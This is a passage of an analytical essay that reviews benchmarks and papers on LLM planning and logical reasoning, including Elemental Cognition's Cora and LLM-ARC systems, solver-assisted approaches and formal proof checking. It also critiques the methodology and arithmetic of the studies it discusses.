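Apple's researchers revised their paper, dropping towers above 12 disks and restricting River Crossing to fewer than six pairs, but they stood by their conclusion. They pointed out that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so of about a thousand. That looks more like a mistake than an attempt to save space. Lawsen's own corrected estimate supports them on this point, since it has models running out of room only at 12 or 13 disks.

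Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) partly repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found some support for both sides. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to reduce the effect of answer length, but it still struggled from about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The smaller boat leaves very few safe sequences, so that puzzle resembles planning a tight timetable more than the Tower of Hanoi does.

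Writing in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus welcomed Apple's study but admitted that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. His better argument was that a model may succeed on an easy test set and its user may then wrongly conclude that it has found a general solution. A business that tried GPT-4 only on staffing problems with two projects could have made that mistake.

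### Later models on planning problems

The strongest evidence against Ferrucci's prediction comes from a competition-style test in which the models had no tools. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight areas, such as transporting packages and stacking blocks. They compared LLMs with classical planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best planner's 234. Some plans ran to hundreds of steps. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with random letters, Gemini still solved 231 tasks, though a model limited to copying familiar word patterns should have done much worse.

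The result is less damaging to Ferrucci's claim about guarantees. A classical planner that fails normally runs out of time or memory, whereas an LLM can return a plan that does not work, so the researchers had to check every plan with separate software. Each planner also ran on a single processor core and used far less energy than the LLMs. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

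Smaller models are less dependable even on easier tasks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports average success rates of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash and 76.6% for GPT-5-mini, each working alone, on four sets of problems from PlanBench, an older planning benchmark.

In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to Elemental Cognition's. They gave six models 200 business problems, including shift scheduling and project planning. They found the best answer to each with Gurobi, a commercial solver, which avoids the GPT-4 test's uncertainty about whether plans were optimal. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, produced valid plans for 65% of the problems and optimal ones for 30.5%. Under Elemental Cognition's half-credit rule, it would score 48%, against GPT-4's 32%, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

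GPT-5.2-pro produced valid plans for 85% of the shift-scheduling problems but only 5% of the project-planning problems. On vehicle routing, 65% of its plans were valid but none was optimal, a more extreme version of GPT-4's pattern on round-the-world tickets. The project-planning result may be weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. All six models gave jobs too little time on nearly every project-planning task, which Tso and colleagues attribute to a systematic misreading of the duration rules. Since models from three companies made the same mistake, the wording of the rules might be partly at fault.

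The models were also unreliable at evaluating their own plans. GPT-5.2-pro gave the wrong cost, profit or other target value for its plan on 22 of the 200 tasks, with a median error of 13.7%.

Accuracy still falls as problems get harder. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 without tools solved 87.6% of an easier set of mathematical constraint problems and 66.9% of a harder one. The harder set includes only problems that at least one leading model failed, which partly explains the drop. Models often stated correctly that a solution existed and then offered one that broke a rule.

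The most recent results are much better. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) contains 1,000 planning problems in Bangla about everyday life in Bangladesh, such as clinic appointments, exam rosters and ferry journeys. Each problem has one correct answer, so a valid plan that is not the best counts as wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 98.7% correctly without tools, even at a low reasoning setting. GPT-6 Luna answered 85.1% correctly, and on problems that had a solution, its accuracy fell from 96% on the easy ones to 69% on the hard ones.

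The same study tested the open model Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on raised the same underlying model's score from 30.9% to 80.3%. That is hard to reconcile with Ferrucci's view that LLMs fail at such problems strictly because of how they work, unless his view applies only to LLMs that answer without reasoning at length.

BanglaPlan includes 256 problems with no solution, so it also measures how often a model wrongly declares a solvable problem impossible, which Elemental Cognition's test did not measure. Qwen made this mistake on 41% of the solvable problems with reasoning off and 2% with reasoning on. GPT-6.1 Sol made it on 0.8%.

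These problems are probably easier than those in ConstraintBench, since volunteers could solve each one from its description. The models are also newer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from them and how much from the problems. GPT-6.1 Sol could still fail to plan a supply chain with thousands of interacting decisions.

GPT-6.1 Sol's 13 mistakes show the part of Ferrucci's complaint that still holds. In six cases it declared a solvable problem impossible. Four plans obeyed the rules but missed the best answer, three of them only on a tie-break. The other three broke a rule. One started an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test when the instructions required 45, and another brought a team back 20 minutes after its deadline. The third went one taka over a budget of 61,799 taka, though GPT-6.1 Sol reported a total of 60,300. A customer who trusted that total would have accepted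 a plan that a solver with the budget encoded would have rejected.

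## Two later systems, for sourced research and for logic problems

In June 2024, Ferrucci and colleagues at Elemental Cognition published papers on two systems that automate work the planning products left to people. Cora, a research assistant, gathers facts from documents itself. LLM-ARC has a language model write a new logic program for every problem, and no developer reads the program first.

### How Cora builds a map of causes

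A drug researcher might want to know whether blocking the enzyme IRAK4 could help patients with rheumatoid arthritis. No single article may be enough to answer this. One article might link the enzyme to a signal inside cells, and another might link that signal to inflamed joints. *Multi-step Inference over Unstructured Data* (Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cora finds and joins such links.

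Most of the reading happens before anyone asks a question. Small language models go through each passage and record what acts on what, along with details such as when, where and how. From one medical sentence, Cora records that the protein IL-33 activates NF-kB by binding to a receptor named ST2. It also records that IL-33 is a cytokine and NF-kB a signaling pathway, so a later search for cytokines can find the sentence.

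When the researcher asks a question, a fine-tuned LLM picks out the concepts in it. A search program then looks for chains of recorded relationships, working forward from the cause and backward from the effect until the two searches meet. It uses A*, a standard path-finding method that needs an estimate of which half-finished paths are worth pursuing. An LLM supplies that estimate from its general knowledge. A* is usually used to find the shortest path, but Cora favors longer ones because they explain more. Every link in the resulting map keeps its source.

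Cora treats each link as one of two general kinds of cause. In an influence, one quantity pushes another up or down, as when a higher dose might reduce symptoms. In a trigger, a state or event, such as a new tariff, sets off a change. The company wrote the rules for how these effects spread in Cogent, so the map and the rules together form a logic program. The reasoning engine runs the program, and an LLM turns the proof into prose.

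Kalyanpur and colleagues also tried Cora on economics, asking what happens to bond yields in an emerging market with falling growth and high inflation. Some chains in the map push yields up and others push them down, and the engine works out the net effect. Given the same question, GPT-4 wrote that two conditions might cancel each other out, even though they could never hold at the same time. A user who disagrees with Cora's answer can delete a link or change its weight and run the engine again.

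The engine's proof depends on the accuracy of the map, which language models extracted. A model may record a cause where the article reported only an association. Causes are also harder to chain than definitions. If all baby elephants are elephants and all elephants are mammals, then all baby elephants are mammals. But if a drug lowers a protein in mice, and that protein worsens a disease in people, the drug may still do nothing for patients. A researcher can check each link against its sources, but somebody still has to judge whether the links can be combined.

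### The medical test

The company compared Cora with three other systems on questions from medical researchers. GPT-4 Turbo answered from memory, Perplexity searched the web, and Elicit searched scholarly articles. Experts checked whether each source existed, whether it supported the claim and whether the claim helped answer the question. The fourth version of the paper keeps the original figures for the first 25 questions and also gives results for 25 "multi-hop" questions, which ask how one thing affects another through intermediate steps.

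| | GPT-4 Turbo | Perplexity | Elicit | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First set* | | | | |
| Claims per answer | 3.52 | 3.60 | 3.96 | 5.04 |
| Invented or unscholarly sources | 42.86% | 0% | 3.82% | 0% |
| Justified claims | 25.00% | 21.11% | 82.83% | 93.65% |
| Justified and relevant claims | 23.86% | 10.00% | 69.70% | 84.92% |
| *Multi-hop set* | | | | |
| Justified claims | 27.88% | 17.65% | 86.40% | 90.30% |
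| Justified and relevant claims | 22.12% | 11.76% | 60.80% | 86.57% |

GPT-4 Turbo's invented sources are unsurprising, since it had no way to look anything up. Perplexity's sources were real, but it attached them to fewer than a quarter of its claims. Elicit's results were much closer to Cora's. In the first set, the experts accepted 82 of Elicit's 99 claims and 118 of Cora's 126. On the multi-hop questions, which Cora was supposed to be especially good at, the gap in justified claims shrank to four percentage points and could easily be due to chance. Cora kept a large lead in relevance, though Kalyanpur and colleagues acknowledge that relevance can be subjective.

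The choice of graders therefore matters, but Kalyanpur and colleagues do not report how many experts took part or whether they knew which system had written each answer. They also gave the experts at most five minutes per claim. Cora highlights the supporting passage, whereas with the other tools, by the company's account, an expert has to read the whole article. An expert who ran out of time on one of Elicit's claims would presumably have marked it unjustified even if the article supported it. Quick checking helps researchers, but it does not make a system's claims correct more often.

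The table for the multi-hop set also contains a mistake that hardly affects the comparison. It lists a bad-source rate of 0.01% for both Perplexity and Elicit, but each system gave fewer than 200 citations, so even one bad source would be more than 0.5%. Someone probably entered a proportion of 0.01, meaning 1%, as a percentage.

A bigger problem for Ferrucci's argument is that the test provides little evidence about the reasoning engine. A claim counts as justified if it correctly paraphrases a real source, so a system that searched well and paraphrased carefully could get a perfect score without reasoning. Some questions in the first set, such as one asking for synonyms of the gene CHEK2, need no reasoning. The company did not test Cora with the engine switched off or measure whether an answer's overall conclusion was true.

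In one printed example, Cora was asked how faulty regulation of neurotrophins, proteins that keep nerve cells alive, affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Cora made five claims with sources, then drew them together in a sixth, concluding that the faulty regulation "directly impacts" the risk. The authors call the answer "completely backed by evidence", but the sixth claim, which is the one that answers the question, has no source, and some of the evidence before it consists of associations and correlations.

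### LLM-ARC and the elephant problem

People still wrote Cora's rules for cause and effect. In *LLM-ARC*, Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write all the rules as a program in ASP, along with tests of whether the program matches the meaning of the English. A solver called Clingo runs both. If the program does not compile or a test fails, the model receives the solver's explanation and can revise the program or the tests up to four times.

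Each test adds some facts and states what should follow. The expected result may be that a conclusion holds in every solution, in at least one or in none, or that the added facts produce a contradiction.

The paper's prompt includes an example about an animal named Jumbo. Every baby elephant is an elephant, every elephant is a mammal, and every mammal is a living being. At least one baby elephant is sleepy. Jumbo cannot be both an elephant and a mammal if he is a living being, and if he is sleepy, he must be one or the other of two things, a baby elephant or a mammal. With shortened names, the program looks like this:

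```
living(X) :- mammal(X).
mammal(X) :- elephant(X).
elephant(X) :- baby(X).
{sleepy(X)} :- baby(X).
:- living(jumbo), elephant(jumbo), mammal(jumbo).
1 {baby(jumbo); mammal(jumbo)} 1 :- sleepy(jumbo).
```

The question is whether Jumbo is sleepy. If the solver assumes he is not, it finds no contradiction, so the premises do not prove that he is. If it assumes he is, it also finds none, because Jumbo could be a mammal of some other kind. The answer is therefore "uncertain".

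A model following the paper's guidelines might test the last line by adding that Jumbo is a sleepy baby elephant and expecting a contradiction. The solver finds one, so the test passes. But the test would pass even if the model had left out the last line, because the line before it already prevents Jumbo from being an elephant. Without the last line, though, the program could no longer show that a sleepy Jumbo must be a mammal.

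Kalyanpur and colleagues say that passing every test does not guarantee a correct answer, partly because a test can pass for the wrong reason. The tests may also miss part of the meaning or get it wrong, since a model that misread the English may repeat the misreading in the tests it writes.

The Jumbo program has a flaw of this kind. Its fourth line allows a baby elephant to be sleepy but does not require that one exists, although the English implies that at least one mammal is sleepy. Statements that something exists are awkward to write in ASP, and the authors list them among the main causes of LLM-ARC's remaining errors.

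Clingo reliably catches simpler mistakes. In the prompt's example repair, a rule about people who drink coffee uses the variable X without specifying what X ranges over. Clingo rejects the rule as "unsafe", and the corrected version adds that X is a person.

The model also has to add facts that the English leaves out. One problem mentions managers and employees without stating that managers are employees. This is obvious to a reader, but the solver can use it only if the model adds it.

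Unlike the LLM Sandwich, LLM-ARC has no person to approve the rules. The model formalizes the problem, and the solver draws the conclusions and runs the checks. In their closing remarks, the authors suggest that "the reasoner is the brain of the system" and the LLM a tool for translation. That seems to overstate the solver's role, because the model determines what the problem is, what background knowledge it needs and what would count as a mistake.

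### The score on FOLIO

The company tested LLM-ARC on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the system has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason step by step | 74.1% |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned on FOLIO's English problems | 80.7% |
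| GPT-4, fine-tuned to translate into logic before answering | 78.17% |
| LLM-ARC, 8 examples, no tests | 74.62% |
| LLM-ARC, 8 examples, with tests | 81.22% |
| LLM-ARC, 20 examples, no tests | 83.25% |
| LLM-ARC, 20 examples, with tests | 85.79% |
| LLM-ARC, fine-tuned on its own successful runs | 88.32% |

All of LLM-ARC's scores fit a total of 197 problems, of which the best version solved 174. The paper mentions 203 problems, but the best score cannot come from that total, because it falls between the scores for 179 correct answers (88.18%) and 180 (88.67%). The paper does not account for the other six problems. If LLM-ARC had failed them all, its best score would have been 85.7%.

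Writing tests raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points (13 problems) with eight examples, but by only five problems with twenty. Sending failures back to the model added at most about five points and stopped helping after two retries. In roughly a third of the remaining failures, the model repeated its earlier program and tests. The eight-example version with tests beat the fine-tuned GPT-4 by one problem, so only the trained version shows a convincing improvement. Even in that version, only 165 programs passed all their tests, so at least nine of the 174 correct answers came from programs that had failed at least one test.

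The previous best result, 78.9%, came from Logic-LM, which also pairs a model with solvers but uses their feedback only to fix syntax errors. The lead of more than nine points does not come from a fair comparison, because Logic-LM was tested on an older version of FOLIO.

FOLIO also has many errors. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues checked FOLIO's validation problems by hand and found that 42.5% of the logic translations were wrong. They also corrected 17 of the answers, or 8.4%, which fits a total of 203 problems. If LLM-ARC was tested on these same problems, a system that reasoned perfectly would have scored about 92%, so LLM-ARC had little room left to improve. If the training problems have as many errors, bad translations might also explain why teaching GPT-4 to translate into logic first did not help.

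### Models with and without solvers in 2025 and 2026

Newer models nearly match LLM-ARC without a solver. *HyperLogic*, a benchmark paper from Fudan University and Tencent, reports that three 2026 models answering directly scored between 84.5% and 86% on 200 FOLIO problems. For *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided FOLIO's mistakes by generating 2,880 logic problems and checking each with a theorem prover. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.03% right. GPT-5.4 got 97.40%, but only 60.31% with its reasoning mode off.

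Some of these problems need chains of 20 steps, for which Ferrucci calculated a 12% chance of success. Gemini and GPT-5.4 stayed accurate even on those. All the problems use a simple kind of logic, whose statements describe one thing at a time and never relate two things, so the results are not evidence about logic in general. They do show that a model can do much of the work Ferrucci wanted to hand to an engine.

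Solvers still help a great deal when a problem has too many possibilities to work through in text. *HyperLogic* (2026) includes 100 problems designed to be too large for that, and no model solved more than 16% of them alone. When the models could write code and call solvers, they all improved by 17 to 40 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 rose from 15.6% to 55.7%.

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) built a system much like LLM-ARC. In their system, a model writes an ASP program and uses Clingo's output to determine whether to revise the program. Across five models, average accuracy rose from 51.3% to 78.0%. On the largest logic-grid puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from solving none to solving all. On one set of problems about conflicting rules, however, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.4%.

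A logically correct program can also fail to finish. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025), GPT-4o wrote programs in the logic language Prolog for similar puzzles, but the programs for many of the larger puzzles ran out of memory and scored zero. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) uses a solver to train the model itself, by sorting the model's ASP statements into good and bad examples. This is similar to LLM-ARC's training on its own successful runs.

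Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, argue that adding a solver moves the risk of faulty reasoning to the step where a model translates English into logic. Their program uses a grammar written by linguists, rather than an LLM, to derive a sentence's possible meanings, and accepts the model's translation only if it matches one of them. It abstains when it cannot finish the analysis. When it was used to filter translations before they reached a solver, every problem it let through was answered correctly.

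That is a much stronger check than a test written by the same model, but it cannot determine which meaning the writer intended. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book, not necessarily the same one. The program would accept either, so someone has to ask which is meant, as with the "bi-weekly" prescription.

### Checking an answer after the model has written it

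Amazon sells a product that uses formal logic only as a check. Customers write down a policy, an LLM answers questions about it, and Automated Reasoning checks test whether the answers agree with the policy. If a company grants leave after twelve months and a chatbot promises it to someone who has worked there for nine months, the check should catch the mistake. Cook (2025), in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, recommends the method for tax rules, personnel policies and the correct use of software. Cook is a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, so he has much the same commercial interest as Ferrucci. He doubts that anyone could write axioms for a good song or prove that a furnace won't break.

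Cook considers it a strength that such tools can return "I don't know" when they cannot prove a statement either way. That ability could help many of the models that guess when they should decline to answer. But the chatbot's answer is in English, so it must be translated before the tool can check it, and here too the translation can contain errors.

The use of a formal system to check a model's reasoning is most advanced in mathematics. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Cook cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a trained model proposes the steps of a proof and Lean checks them. He credits Lean with keeping AlphaProof from generating false arguments.

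This supports Ferrucci's view that the guarantee has to come from a formal system. AlphaProof's model can propose a bad step, but Lean keeps it out of the finished proof.

It is hard to reconcile with his view that the model cannot supply the reasoning. Here the model looks for the argument, which in Ferrucci's design is the engine's job. The computer-checked proof that OpenAI's models found in October 2026 is also evidence against that view. A model might well go wrong without a proof checker to catch its mistakes, but catching mistakes is a much smaller job than the one Ferrucci gave to the engine.

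Few businesses can get a guarantee this easily. Mathematicians can often state a conjecture in a few lines of Lean, then check those lines and the definitions behind them. The rules for a round-the-world ticket are much longer, and an airline has to state all of them correctly before it can rely on a proof about somebody's trip.
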